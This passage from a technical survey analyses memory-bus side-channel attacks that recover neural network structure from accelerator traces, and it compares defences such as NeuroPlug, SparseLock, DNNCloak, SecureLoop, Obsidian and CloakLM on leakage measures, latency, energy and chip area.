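The leakage is 1 bit if a filter is equally likely to be 3×3 or 5×5 and the trace always reveals which, and 0 if the trace is unrelated to the filter. Estimates from a limited number of traces are usually above zero even without a leak, because some patterns arise by chance. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) therefore calculates the highest value that chance alone would plausibly produce, and counts only a measurement above that limit as a leak. The tests typically use a million runs.

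Correlation is easy to calculate but detects only linear relationships. If a secret is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the attacker sees its square, the correlation between the two is zero, even though the attacker learns whether the secret is 0.

By a result called the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate of a hidden value is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate Fisher information from the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of successive observed values:

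FI = Σ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

This version compares neighbouring bars of a histogram. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 0.11, and three equal probabilities give 0. This comparison is a reasonable measure if a change in the secret shifts the whole histogram sideways. But a smooth histogram scores low whether or not it shifts, so a low score alone doesn't show that the secret is safe.

The sixth measure is the accuracy of the stolen model. In a simulated attack on NeuroPlug, the best nine networks the attacker could build classified only 10% to 20% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about as many as randomly generated networks did. But an attacker who ignored the trace and trained an ordinary VGG-16 could expect about 91%, the accuracy of the network that NeuroPlug was protecting. The low figures may therefore show that the attack produced badly designed candidates. *Defensive ML* (2023)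 similarly argues that defeating one classifier isn't enough, because the attacker can always switch to a better one, so a defence has to hold against the best possible classifier.

### How NeuroPlug compares with random data

Shrivastava and Sarangi ran the 2018 attack against several defences and compared the results with random data unrelated to the network. The table covers two clues, traffic volume and the distance between writing a value and reading it back. The SparseLock column comes from the earlier paper, which gives identical figures for NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak.

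| Clue and measure | NeurObfuscator | DNNCloak | SparseLock | NeuroPlug | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: mutual information | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.436 | 0.234 |
| Traffic: correlation | 0.959 | 0.923 | 0.566 | 0.243 | 0.211 |
| Traffic: Fisher information | 0.658 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Distance: mutual information | 0.859 | 0.635 | 0.331 | 0.456 | 0.324 |
| Distance: correlation | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
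| Distance: Fisher information | 1.9 | 0.236 | 0.103 | 0.222 | 0.430 |

NeuroPlug has the lowest correlations of the four defences, and they are close to those of random data. Its mutual information for traffic is about half of DNNCloak's, but at 0.436 it is well above the 0.234 for random data. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe the leaked information as very similar to a truly random source, which fits the correlations better than the mutual information. They don't report how much the mutual information for random data varies between samples, so it is hard to tell how much of NeuroPlug's excess is a real leak. SparseLock has lower mutual information for distance than NeuroPlug and almost matches random data.

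SparseLock, NeuroPlug and DNNCloak all have lower Fisher information than random data on both clues. Smoother histograms would explain this, so the lower values aren't evidence of better protection.

A separate test used 2,048 traces to see whether HuffDuff could find filter sizes in VGG-16's first five layers. NeuroPlug's Fisher information was within 6% of the random case, and its mutual information was also close. The traces passed a runs test, which checks whether high and low values occur in random order, with an average p-value of 0.41 (a value below 0.05 would have suggested a pattern). But measurements can pass this test and still reveal the secret. If the accelerator adds fresh noise to 50,000 bytes in one network and 90,000 in another, both streams look random, but their averages differ by 40,000 bytes.

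These tests also provide little evidence about an attacker who can measure many runs. Suppose two possible layers differ by 1,000 bytes, and the accelerator adds the uniform noise from the first example. The attacker's best guess is right about 56% of the time after one run and about 98% of the time after averaging 100 runs. A measure calculated for single traces would show only a small leak. The HuffDuff test used 2,048 traces, under 4% of the 60,000 runs that Shrivastava and Sarangi allowed themselves against other defences.

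### How the estimate reaches 10⁷⁰ structures

NeuroPlug's main protection against repetition is compression. Shrivastava and Sarangi grant the attacker enough runs to remove all the random noise, which leaves:

Y = βX + α

Here β is the layer's actual compression ratio and α is the secret constant. The attacker knows neither, so one measurement is consistent with many sizes. Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate the rank of the true size to find out how many sizes are consistent.

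1. The attacker assigns a probability to each possible α and subtracts it from Y. The result is U.
2. The attacker studies nine published networks to learn which compression ratios are plausible, and assigns a probability to each possible value of 1/β. This is V.
3. Since X = U · V, the attacker combines the two sets of probabilities into one for X.
4. The attacker rules out sizes that aren't divisible by a square, and moves their probability to the nearest sizes that are.
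5. The attacker sorts the remaining sizes by probability and tries the most likely first. The position of the true size is the rank for that layer.
6. Multiplying the ranks of all the layers gives the search space for the network.

The third step uses the Mellin transform, which replaces a set of probabilities f(x) with a function of a new variable s:

M(s) = ∫ xˢ⁻¹ f(x) dx

The transform of X is the average value of X raised to the power s − 1. X is the product of U and V, which are independent, and the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The transform of X is therefore the transform of U times the transform of V. The attacker multiplies these two transforms, then reverses the transform to get the probabilities for X. The method is much like adding logarithms to multiply numbers, and a standard fast algorithm does most of the calculation.

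With only a few values, the attacker can do the third step by hand. Suppose Y is 120,000 bytes, α is 20,000 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and 1/β is 2 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 4.

| α | 1/β | Size X | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 240,000 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 400,000 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 480,000 | 0.10 | 4 |

If the true size is 400,000 bytes, its rank is 3. For s = 2, the transform is the ordinary average. U averages 108,000 and V averages 2.5, and the product of these averages, 270,000, equals the average of X.

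For VGG-16, Shrivastava and Sarangi report a search space of about 10⁷⁰ with compression and 10²⁶ with the same secret padding but no compression. Compression therefore enlarges the search space by a factor of 10⁴⁴, although they give the factor as 10⁷⁰ in their introduction. If the search space is spread evenly over 13 convolutional layers, each layer has about 240,000 possible sizes with compression and 100 without. They also report 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18 and 10²⁶ for AlexNet, both with compression.

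Nobody could train 10²⁶ networks either, so by this measure secret fixed padding alone would stop an attacker who has to test every combination. Compression would matter only if the attacker found a shortcut.

The estimate also depends on what the attacker believes about α and β. The true size had the highest rank when Shrivastava and Sarangi assumed that all values were equally likely, which describes a poorly informed attacker. They let α range from 100 to 6,422,528 bytes in the rank calculation but capped the noise at 8,000 bytes when they measured speed, so the reported security and speed may come from different settings. Apart from a small apparent misprint, the five layer sizes in the rank calculation match VGG-11, not VGG-16. The second layer of VGG-16 has an input of 3,211,264 bytes, but the list gives 802,816.

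### Checking one layer at a time

Multiplying the ranks makes sense only if the attacker can't confirm a guess for one layer without guessing all the others. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume this, arguing that the attacker has to choose dimensions for the whole network, train it and measure its accuracy. If the attacker could check each layer separately, the number of guesses for each layer would be added instead of multiplied. Thirteen layers with 240,000 possible sizes each would then need about 3 million checks instead of 10⁷⁰.

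In practice, layers depend on each other because neighbouring layers share dimensions. Designers also repeat blocks and tend to double the number of channels when they halve the width. If the owner uses one α for the whole model, the attacker has to guess it only once. Each of these links rules out some of the combinations included in the product. Compression makes the links harder to use, because the attacker sees each array only after it has shrunk by an unknown factor.

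Repeated runs with different images may help an attacker narrow down β. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that averaging over images is no use, because the attacker doesn't know how β changes in the deeper layers. But β can never exceed 1, so βX is always a lower limit on X. An attacker could search for images that leave few zeros in a feature map and use the largest βX they find to rule out smaller sizes. They would still have to estimate α, and the method wouldn't work on filters, whose compression doesn't depend on the image.

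A more serious shortcut is to check whole published networks. The nine networks that supply the attacker's compression ratios include VGG-16 itself. An attacker could compress trained copies of all nine, predict how many bins each layer would fill, and look for the best match with the trace. The victim's weights might compress differently and noise would make the match less clear, but the attacker would have only nine candidates, with many layers to compare for each. The estimate of 10⁷⁰ applies to an attacker who builds up a structure from individual layer sizes, so it is more relevant to an original design than to a standard network that a company has retrained.

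The product also applies only to an attacker who needs the exact sizes. Hu and colleagues fooled ResNet-18 using substitute models whose dimensions were only roughly right, so an attacker who wants adversarial examples could stop much earlier.

An attacker with physical access might also be able to combine the memory trace with measurements of power or radiation, which NeuroPlug's threat model excludes. If either measurement revealed the dimensions of a single layer, the attacker could calculate how that layer's traffic relates to its size and test guesses for the neighbouring layers.

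### No independent attack so far

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent attack on NeuroPlug or SparseLock, so all the published security results for both come from their designers. The lack of a successful attack is weak evidence that they are secure, since there is no sign that anyone else has tried.

Recent attacks have targeted related systems. *Double Strike* (January 2026) breaks a defence that relies on approximate computation. *SparSEEty* (August 2026) recovers users' text from language-model servers that skip unnecessary work. The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, and the attack remains accurate for most models when only half of the relevant computation runs on the main processor. The paper says off-chip memory accesses might reveal the same information, but leaves them to future research. NeuroPlug's tests don't cover attacks that recover users'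 input, because they measure only what a trace reveals about the network.

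## What protection costs in latency, energy and chip area

Researchers test these defences on different devices and against different baselines, so the published overheads aren't directly comparable. In the table, latency is the protected design's running time divided by the baseline's, so 1.00 means no slowdown. A dash marks a missing value.

| Defence | Baseline | Workload | Simulator or device | Latency | Energy or power | Area |
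|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone (GuardNN) | unprotected accelerator | several networks | FPGA prototype | 1.00–1.03 | 1.8% more power (estimate for a TPU) | 0.3% more (estimate for a TPU) |
| Oblivious RAM | – | – | – | about 10 (cited, not measured) | – | – |
| Traffic shaping | unshaped accelerator | six image classifiers | VTA | 1.15 | – | – |
| Shuffling at layer boundaries | unprotected accelerator | four small networks | simulation | – (4.5–39% more accesses) | – | – |
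| DNNCloak, 40% of weights pruned | unpruned, unencrypted | VGG-16, VGG-19, AlexNet, LeNet | USIMM | 0.86 (memory only) | – | – |
| DNNCloak, no pruning | unpruned, unencrypted | same four | USIMM | 1.26 (memory only) | – | – |
| NeurObfuscator | original network | standard classifiers | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | 1.37 | – | none (software) |
| ReDLock | original network | standard classifiers | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | about 2 | – | none (software) |
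| DNN-Alias | original network | random and standard classifiers | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | about 1.4 | – | none (software) |
| SparseLock | unprotected accelerator | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | Timeloop and Ramulator | 0.59 | 6.36 µW (doubtful) | 0.048 mm², without buffers |
| NeuroPlug | DNNCloak | VGG-16, ResNet-18, AlexNet | Timeloop and Ramulator | 0.87 | 130 mW | 1.58 mm² |

Ahmadi and colleagues give the figures for both DNN-Alias and oblivious RAM, but they measured only those for DNN-Alias. NeurObfuscator's overhead varies with the owner's latency budget.

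Energy is the largest gap in the data. None of the structure-hiding designs in the table has a figure for energy per inference, although many of them add off-chip traffic, which uses a lot of energy.

### How pruning and compression change the baseline

DNNCloak appears twice because Che and Wang prune the network as well as disguising it. Their baseline is neither pruned nor encrypted. Memory time falls to 0.86 times the baseline when 40% of the weights are removed, but rises to 1.26 times without pruning. The owner could also prune an unprotected network and store it compactly, so the 26% increase is a better estimate of the overhead of hiding the structure.

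Most of that increase comes from the extra reads and writes. At a divide rate of 32 with a 32-kilobyte buffer, splitting layers and holding back part of each output increased memory time by 6% to 28%, depending on the network. Adding dummy accesses during pooling brought the average increase to 26%.

The saving from pruning depends on how the simulation stores weights. At eight bytes per weight, a 3×3 slice of a filter takes 72 bytes, so the processor has to fetch two 64-byte memory blocks. After pruning removes three weights, the other six and their header fit in one block. Memory time therefore fell to 0.73 times the baseline for VGG-16 and 0.69 times for VGG-19, which use 3×3 filters throughout. It rose slightly for AlexNet and LeNet, which mainly use 5×5 filters, to 1.02 and 1.08 times the baseline.

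An accelerator that stores one byte per weight would lose this advantage. Six remaining weights would take six bytes and their header about four, for a total of about ten bytes, compared with nine for the unpruned slice.

Che and Wang also report that DNNCloak needs 54% of the memory time of a fully encrypted network. But full encryption raised memory time by 59% in their simulation, whereas MGX encrypted everything with a slowdown of less than 1%. Encrypting only part of the weights would save very little time compared with a design like MGX. Che and Wang also took their traces from a program running on an ordinary processor and replayed them in a memory simulator, so their results don't show how much of the delay an accelerator could hide by doing arithmetic while it waits.

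Compression also makes it hard to tell how much NeuroPlug's protection slows the accelerator. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that NeuroPlug is 15.48% faster than DNNCloak, but that compression alone made the unprotected baseline 2.52 times as fast. A designer deciding whether to hide the network's structure should compare NeuroPlug with that compressed, unprotected accelerator.

They describe NeuroPlug's slowdown against the uncompressed baseline as minimal, and a comparison with SparseLock allows a rough estimate. On the same simulated accelerator, NeurObfuscator's changes performed 2.88 times worse than SparseLock and 1.8 times worse than NeuroPlug. SparseLock ran at 1.7 times the baseline's speed, which suggests this speed for NeuroPlug:

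1.7 × 1.8 / 2.88 ≈ 1.06 times the baseline

Comparing the two papers through DNNCloak gives a figure as high as 1.33. By these estimates, NeuroPlug takes between 1.9 and 2.4 times as long as compression alone, while SparseLock takes about 1.5 times as long. The range is approximate because the two papers used slightly different sets of networks, but it suggests a much larger slowdown from secrecy than a 15.48% speedup does.

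Empty space in the bins probably accounts for only a small part of the loss. Leaving 8,000 bytes of every 60,000-byte bin empty would increase traffic by about 15%. The rule that every bin must take as long as a full one may account for more of the loss.

### Area and power of the added circuits

NeuroPlug's extra hardware occupies 1.58 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process, equal to about 29% of the area of the 5.5-square-millimetre accelerator that Shrivastava and Sarangi compare it with. The circuits that generate noise, fill bins and compute addresses occupy only 0.013 square millimetres. The compression and encryption engines take up 0.77, and buffers appear to account for the remaining 0.80. A chip that already compresses and encrypts its data would therefore mainly need to add buffers, equal to about 15% of the accelerator's area.

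The 29% may be too low. Shrivastava and Sarangi don't say which manufacturing process the 5.5 square millimetres refers to, and an accelerator designed for an older process would be smaller at 28 nanometres, which would raise the percentage. They also designed the added circuits to run at 400 megahertz, while the simulated configuration lists 1.6 gigahertz. The 1.6 gigahertz may be the memory's speed, but if it is the accelerator's, the engines might have to be larger to keep up.

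SparseLock's hardware figures are hard to reconcile with NeuroPlug's. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that all of SparseLock's added circuits together occupy 0.048 square millimetres and use 6.36 microwatts, also at 28 nanometres. NeuroPlug's compression and encryption engines alone occupy 16 times the area and use about 15,000 times as much power. A few microwatts is implausibly little for pipelined AES engines, so "microwatts" may be a misprint for "milliwatts".

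The energy of an inference depends on its duration as well as its power. NeuroPlug's extra 130 milliwatts would add 1.3 millijoules to an inference that takes 10 milliseconds, and 13 millijoules to one that takes 100. A full comparison would also need to include DRAM energy, which compression reduces and padding increases.

### Choosing a mapping for an encrypted accelerator

Some of the overhead comes from running a protected accelerator with a mapping chosen for an unprotected one. Lee, Yan and colleagues, in *SecureLoop* (2023), describe a tool that includes encryption when it searches for mappings. All off-chip data passes through both the memory interface and the encryption engine, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

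effective bandwidth = min(memory bandwidth, encryption bandwidth)

If the accelerator transfers data while it computes, a layer takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. Suppose the compiler can choose between two mappings. Mapping A keeps all the multipliers busy but reads some data twice. Mapping B reads less but leaves some multipliers idle.

| Mapping | Arithmetic time | Traffic volume | Layer time at 20 GB/s | Layer time at 10 GB/s |
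|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 µs | 4 MB | 200 µs | 400 µs |
| B | 300 µs | 2 MB | 300 µs | 300 µs |

A is faster when memory delivers 20 gigabytes per second. If the encryption engine can handle only 10 gigabytes per second, A has to wait for data and B is faster. A compiler that still picks A makes the layer a third slower than it would be with B.

A faster encryption engine would avoid the problem but take up more chip area. Lee and colleagues calculate that three fully pipelined engines, one each for inputs, outputs and filters, would need 416,700 logic gates, about 35% of the logic in Eyeriss. GuardNN's estimate of 0.3% was for a much larger data-centre chip. The percentage of a chip used for encryption is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the chip's size.

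In a 2023 talk also titled *SecureLoop*, Lee reports that adding multipliers brings no speedup when the encryption engine is slow, and that a smaller on-chip buffer doesn't hurt performance if the engine is fast enough. Lee recommends giving more area to encryption and arithmetic and less to the buffer. That advice suits a design that only encrypts, but NeuroPlug and DNNCloak also need buffer space to disguise the trace.

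### Fitting authentication blocks to tiles

The tool also sets the size of what Lee and colleagues call an authentication block, the data covered by one integrity tag. Small blocks need many tags, but large ones are more likely to cross the edge of a tile, which makes the accelerator read data it doesn't need.

Take a feature map that one layer writes in tiles 30 values wide and 30 high. The next layer reads only the right-hand 20 columns. If each block covers u neighbouring values, counted row by row, block k starts in this column:

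start = (u × k) mod 30

The expression "mod 30" means the remainder after division by 30. In general, if the written tile is w wide and the next layer needs the last v columns, that layer has to read every block for which:

(u × k) mod w ≥ w − v − u + 1

(The equation in the paper has a minimum where it appears to need a maximum, but its three overlap conditions lead to this rule.)

With blocks of 10, the right-hand side is 1. The blocks start in columns 0, 10 and 20, so the accelerator reads two blocks from each row and gets only the 600 values it needs. Slightly smaller blocks of 9 make the traffic much worse, because the accelerator has to read 90 blocks, or 810 values, including 210 it doesn't need. The tool uses a fast method from number theory to count the blocks, so it can try every size without simulating each transfer.

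The direction of the blocks also matters. If they run down the columns, a block size of 300 divides the tile into three strips, each 10 columns wide. The next layer uses exactly two of these strips, so it reads two tags instead of 60 and doesn't read any data it won't use. The rule from Xuan and colleagues, which sets each side of a block to a greatest common divisor, gives the same 10-by-30 block without a search.

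### Why the best mapping for each layer may not suit the whole network

A conventional tool finds the fastest mapping for each layer separately. But one layer writes the tags that the next layer has to check, so a fast mapping for the first can cause extra reads in the second. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the first layer writes three tiles side by side and the second reads the same feature map as a 2×2 grid. If each written tile is one block, the second layer's first tile overlaps two blocks, and the accelerator reads twice as much data as it needs.

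The accelerator could read the feature map back after the first layer and write new tags that suit the second layer, but this extra pass adds traffic and delay. SecureLoop instead searches for layer mappings that work well together.

1. An ordinary mapping search, using the effective bandwidth, finds the six best mappings for each layer.
2. The tool calculates the best authentication blocks for the top mapping of every layer.
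3. It picks a layer at random, swaps in another of that layer's six mappings and recalculates the cost of the whole network.
4. It always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, then returns to the third step.

This method is called simulated annealing. The tool accepts a change if this value is larger than a random number between 0 and 1:

e^((old cost − new cost) / t)

The "temperature" t falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the cost by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance when t is 10 and a 14% chance when t is 1. Early in the search, the tool can therefore give up a good mapping for one layer to reach a better combination. Ten connected layers have 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) combinations, and the tool tries 1,000 changes by default.

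In a test with MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, allowing two mappings per layer instead of one made the network about 5% faster, and the benefit levelled off at around six mappings. The tool handles the layers before and after a pooling step or a bypass separately, because Lee and colleagues assume that those operations need a separate pass over the data and new tags anyway.

The resulting schedules were 3% to 33% faster than schedules that made each tile one authentication block, and they cut the extra traffic from encryption and tags by 37% to 94%. The energy-delay product (energy multiplied by running time) improved by up to 50.2%. Because this figure includes the speedup, energy alone fell by less than half. In a poster on the tool, Lee and colleagues add that deeper networks benefited more.

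### Adding traffic shaping to the search

SecureLoop leaves the addresses and timing visible. *Obsidian* applies a similar search to an accelerator that also shapes its traffic and clears data left on the chip, so that another program can't read it later. If we ignore queues, the time for a layer is roughly:

time = max(arithmetic time, traffic volume / slowest rate) + data cleared / clearing rate

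The slowest of memory, encryption and the shaper now limits the data rate. If a mapping leaves more data in the buffer, clearing the buffer may also take longer.

Shaping changes which mapping saves energy, because the shaper sends data at a constant rate for as long as the layer runs. At 10 gigabytes per second, mapping B from the earlier example runs for 300 microseconds, so 3 megabytes cross the bus, of which 1 megabyte is dummy traffic. Suppose a third mapping, C, needs 2.5 megabytes of data and 260 microseconds of arithmetic. In that time 2.6 megabytes cross the bus, of which only 0.1 megabytes is dummy traffic. C therefore causes less total traffic than B, even though it moves more real data.

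Obsidian searches for mappings and authentication blocks in two stages. It first uses simulated annealing to find a shortlist, with an analytical model estimating the performance of many candidates. The compiler then profiles the shortlisted mappings in a cycle-accurate simulator, which models the accelerator one clock cycle at a time. Simulation is much slower per mapping, but it can detect delays that don't show up in an average rate. For example, two mappings may move the same amount of data, but if one sends its requests in bursts, some will have to wait in the shaper's queue.

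The baseline is a protected accelerator that combines security features from GuardNN and SESAME.

| Reduction | Cloud accelerator | Small device |
|---|---|---|
| Latency, analytical stage | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Further latency, simulation stage | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Energy, analytical stage | 24% | 19% |
| Further energy, simulation stage | 13.8% | 13.1% |

If each second-stage figure is relative to the result of the first stage, the two stages together cut latency by about 28% in the cloud and 20% on the small device. The energy saving on the small device is less certain, because the paper gives the first-stage reduction as 19% in its abstract and 8.4% in its results. The total saving would be about 30% if the 19% figure is correct and 20% if the 8.4% figure is.

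These reductions measure how much a better mapping can save once the protection is in place. They don't measure the remaining overhead compared with an unprotected accelerator, whose compiler could also have searched for a better mapping.

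## What a compiler's layout of feature maps can hide

A compiler usually chooses a feature map layout for speed, but it could also choose one that reveals less on the memory bus. The layout determines which feature maps leave the chip, where they are stored and how much space they take up. Changing it needs no new circuits, so it could protect accelerators already in use. The table lists the main choices and how each affects what a memory trace reveals.

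| Choice | Clue it removes | Clues it leaves | Clue it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a map on the chip | the map's size and read-after-write link | filter reads, running time | a gap in the chain of maps, which shows that the missing one fits in the buffer |
| Fuse layers | sizes and links of all maps inside the group | filter reads, running time | repeated reads of the layers' filters in turn |
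| Round allocations up to common sizes | the map's exact size | links, filter reads, running time | none, if the accelerator also writes and reads the padding |
| Reuse or interleave addresses | the map's unbroken address range | links, number of addresses | overwriting, which shows that no later layer needs the old data |
| Reorder tiles | row length, tile shape | total size, links | extra reads where two layers' tiles don't match |
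| Vary the layout between builds | an exact match with recordings of other copies | everything that stays the same in all builds | differences between builds, which expose the padding |

### Pinning and fusion

Most custom accelerators let the compiler decide what to keep in the on-chip buffer. *Pin or Fuse?* (Jeong, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), a paper about performance, combines two ways of using that buffer to reduce traffic. Pinning keeps a whole feature map on the chip until the next layer has used it, while fusion passes it to that layer tile by tile.

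Fusion can require more arithmetic, because an accelerator that doesn't keep the rows shared by neighbouring tiles has to compute them again. If the second layer has 3×3 filters, cutting a 56-row map into four tiles means computing six rows twice, or about 11% more work for the layer that produces the map. Pinning avoids this extra work, but the whole map has to fit in the buffer.

On a commercial accelerator, combining pinning and fusion halved the off-chip transfer of feature maps and improved latency by 15% on average compared with the best earlier fusion method, without additional hardware. Keeping feature maps out of the memory trace can therefore make a network faster, whereas most defences slow it down. However, Jeong and colleagues did not design the method as a defence, and their results don't show how much an attacker could still learn.

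An attacker who knows the buffer's size can tell that any missing map is small enough to fit in it. Fusion can reveal more specific information. As Shrivastava and Sarangi describe it, NeuroPlug would fuse two layers by splitting the input if space is short and reading both layers' filters for each part. Unless these reads were disguised further, an observer would see them alternate between two filter regions and could count the parts.

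An attacker with access inside the chip can find layer boundaries without the feature maps. Weerasena and Mishra point out that some accelerators reconfigure themselves before each layer, for example by switching links between processing elements on or off. The attacker can listen for the control messages used in this reconfiguration, which pinning does not affect.

### A worked layout

The following example is hypothetical and comes from none of the papers. An accelerator stores one byte per value and has a 524,288-byte buffer. Three feature maps follow one another in a network:

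1. The first map is 56×56×256, or 802,816 bytes.
2. A layer with 128 filters of 1×1 turns it into a map of 56×56×128, or 401,408 bytes.
3. A layer with 128 filters of 3×3, followed by 2×2 pooling, turns that into a map of 28×28×128, or 100,352 bytes.

The accelerator writes each map once and reads it once, unless the compiler pins it. The table counts only feature map traffic.

| Layout | First map (bytes) | Second map (bytes) | Third map (bytes) | Traffic volume (bytes) |
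|---|---|---|---|---|
| All maps off the chip | 802,816 | 401,408 | 100,352 | 2,609,152 |
| Second map pinned | 802,816 | on the chip | 100,352 | 1,806,336 |
| Second map pinned, others rounded up to multiples of 262,144 | 1,048,576 | on the chip | 262,144 | 2,621,440 |

The third layout moves 45% more data than the second, which a compiler optimizing only for speed would choose. The third layout moves only 0.5% more data than the first, so comparing those two understates the overhead of its protection.

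Rounding can also add traffic without hiding much about a map's size. An attacker who sees the first map occupy 1,048,576 bytes knows that its true size is between 786,433 and 1,048,576 bytes. Many image classifiers have maps that are 7, 14, 28, 56, 112 or 224 values wide, and the number of channels is a power of two. Every such map has a size of 49 × 2ⁿ bytes, and only one of those sizes, 802,816, falls within the range. An attacker who expects ordinary dimensions can therefore work out the size of this map, even though the accelerator has moved 31% more data. The third map is better protected, because 200,704, 100,352, 50,176 and several smaller sizes all round up to 262,144.

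A compiler could choose its common sizes with these conventions in mind. If it rounds each map up to 50,176, 200,704, 802,816 or 3,211,264 bytes, each allocation above the smallest could hold a map of either of two ordinary sizes. The first map then needs no padding and the third takes up 200,704 bytes. The total is 2,007,040 bytes, or 11% more than with pinning alone. The overhead is low partly by luck, since a map of 401,408 bytes would have doubled in size.

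Allocating the extra space isn't enough. As with any dummy data, the accelerator has to write the padding and read it back.

### What the filters reveal

None of these layouts changes the filter reads, which are enough to recover most of the pinned map's dimensions. Suppose the attacker has worked through the earlier layers and knows that the first map has 256 channels. The accelerator then reads 32,768 bytes of filters, so:

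K · R² = 32,768 / 256 = 128

Filters nearly always have an odd width, and the only odd value of R that fits is 1. This gives K = 128, so the pinned map has 128 channels. The next 147,456 bytes of filters give K · R² = 147,456 / 128 = 1,152, so that layer could have 128 filters of 3×3 or 1,152 filters of 1×1. An exact size for the third map would rule out the 1×1 filters, because 100,352 bytes can't be divided equally among 1,152 channels. Rounding the map's size would leave both possible, although 1,152 is an unusual number of filters.

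The attacker still lacks only the pinned map's height and width. With 128 channels, a square map wider than 64 would not fit in the buffer. The map is probably 56 wide, like the one before it, or 28, like the one after it. The real layers need about 565 million multiplications. If the network reduced the width at any earlier point, the two layers would need at most 218 million, so the running time should reveal the map's width.

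A compiler could store the two layers' filters back to back, so that the attacker sees one region of 180,224 bytes. If the attacker knows that one map is missing and that the third map has 128 channels, the equation becomes:

K · (256·R₁² + 128·R₂²) = 180,224

Here K is the number of channels in the pinned map, and R₁ and R₂ are the two layers' filter widths. Among widths of 1, 3 and 5, only R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 3 give a whole number for K, again 128.

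The feature map layout therefore doesn't hide this layer. An attacker can apply the same reasoning from the start of a network, because a colour image has three channels and each layer's filters reveal the number of channels in its output. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to disguise the filters too, with dummy reads or compression.

### Moving data to different addresses

A compiler normally reuses the memory of feature maps that no later layer needs. In the simplest arrangement, one layer reads region X and writes region Y, and the next reads Y and writes X. An observer sees the two regions swap roles at every layer boundary, which makes the boundaries easier to find.

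Less regular reuse would avoid that pattern but keep the read-after-write links. An attacker with a complete trace can match each read to the latest write at the same address, no matter how many maps have used that address before. Reuse might mislead an attacker who records only part of the trace and misses an intervening write. Reuse also reveals something about bypasses, since the accelerator can't overwrite a map that a later layer still has to read.

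Interleaving alternates blocks from two feature maps in memory. The address range then covers both maps, so its length no longer reveals the size of either. But a layer that uses only one map reads every other block, and the attacker can count those blocks. The accelerator could disguise the count by reading both maps, but this would add dummy traffic.

Reordering tiles removes a different clue, the skips between memory reads. The first map in the example has rows of 56 × 256 = 14,336 bytes. If the accelerator stores the map row by row and needs a tile from its left half, it reads 7,168 bytes, skips 7,168 and repeats. The skips reveal the length of a row, and an attacker who knows the number of channels can calculate the width. Storing each tile as one unbroken stretch removes the skips, as does NeuroPlug's curve ordering, but the map's total size remains visible.

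Reordering also doesn't change the average time between writing a tile and reading it. If the accelerator writes four tiles at times 1 to 4 and reads them in the same order at times 5 to 8, each wait is 4 units. If it reads them in reverse order, the waits are 7, 5, 3 and 1, which also average 4. Shrivastava and Sarangi make a similar point about shuffled addresses.

A secret tile shape may also conflict with integrity checks. Xuan and colleagues choose tag blocks that fit the tiles of both the layer that writes a map and the layer that reads it. Under their rule, tiles 14 and 9 rows high would share no block taller than one row, so the accelerator would need many more tags.

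### Changing the layout between builds

If the owner compiles a separate version for every device, someone with a single device sees the same layout in every run, so they learn nothing new about the padding by repeating their measurements. Recordings from other devices won't match exactly.

If each device has a different secret layout, an attacker who buys several can compare their measurements and use the smallest, much as with noisy runs. Giving every device the same layout would prevent this comparison, but a leak from one device would then expose all of them. In both cases, the filters keep their real sizes unless the compiler disguises them too.

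Trawicki and colleagues propose making a model a "moving target" by using the compiler to retune it after the system detects an attack. They haven't tested the idea. It would suit attacks that leave signs in software, but the system may be unable to detect someone who silently records a memory bus. They also suggest tuning the most revealing operations first, to reduce the computation that each new version needs.

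### CloakLM and the layout of graphics memory

*CloakLM* (2026) tests a changing memory layout on large language models, but it protects their weights and not their structure, which its threat model assumes the attacker already knows. The weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, and serving software normally stores each array in long unbroken stretches, so an attacker who copies the memory can reconstruct the model.

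The defence is aimed at three kinds of outsider:

- someone who controls another machine or virtual machine in the data centre
- someone with another graphics processor on the same high-speed network
- someone with a probe on PCIe, the link between the server's main processor and the graphics processor

These attackers can get raw data but don't have the tables that show where each array is stored. The operating system, drivers and serving software on the model's own machine have to be trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can read those tables.

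CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order and scatters their 2-megabyte memory pages. It can move the pages again while the model is in use. It also fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with harmless transfers, which slows down anyone trying to copy the memory over that link. The model's virtual addresses stay the same, so its code doesn't have to change.

For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the share of address ranges backed by unbroken physical memory fell from 91.41% to 2.38%. In one test, the researchers copied the memory, grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt unprotected models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild a protected 64-megabyte model in the same time. That model would occupy 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) ways.

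An emulated attack on the PCIe link used recorded transfers instead of a physical probe. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a reconstructed two-category classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing.

The shuffling had no measurable effect on the speed of normal inference. Moving the pages took about 1.5 seconds per graphics processor, so shuffling very often would slow the service. The extra PCIe traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model, but it increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

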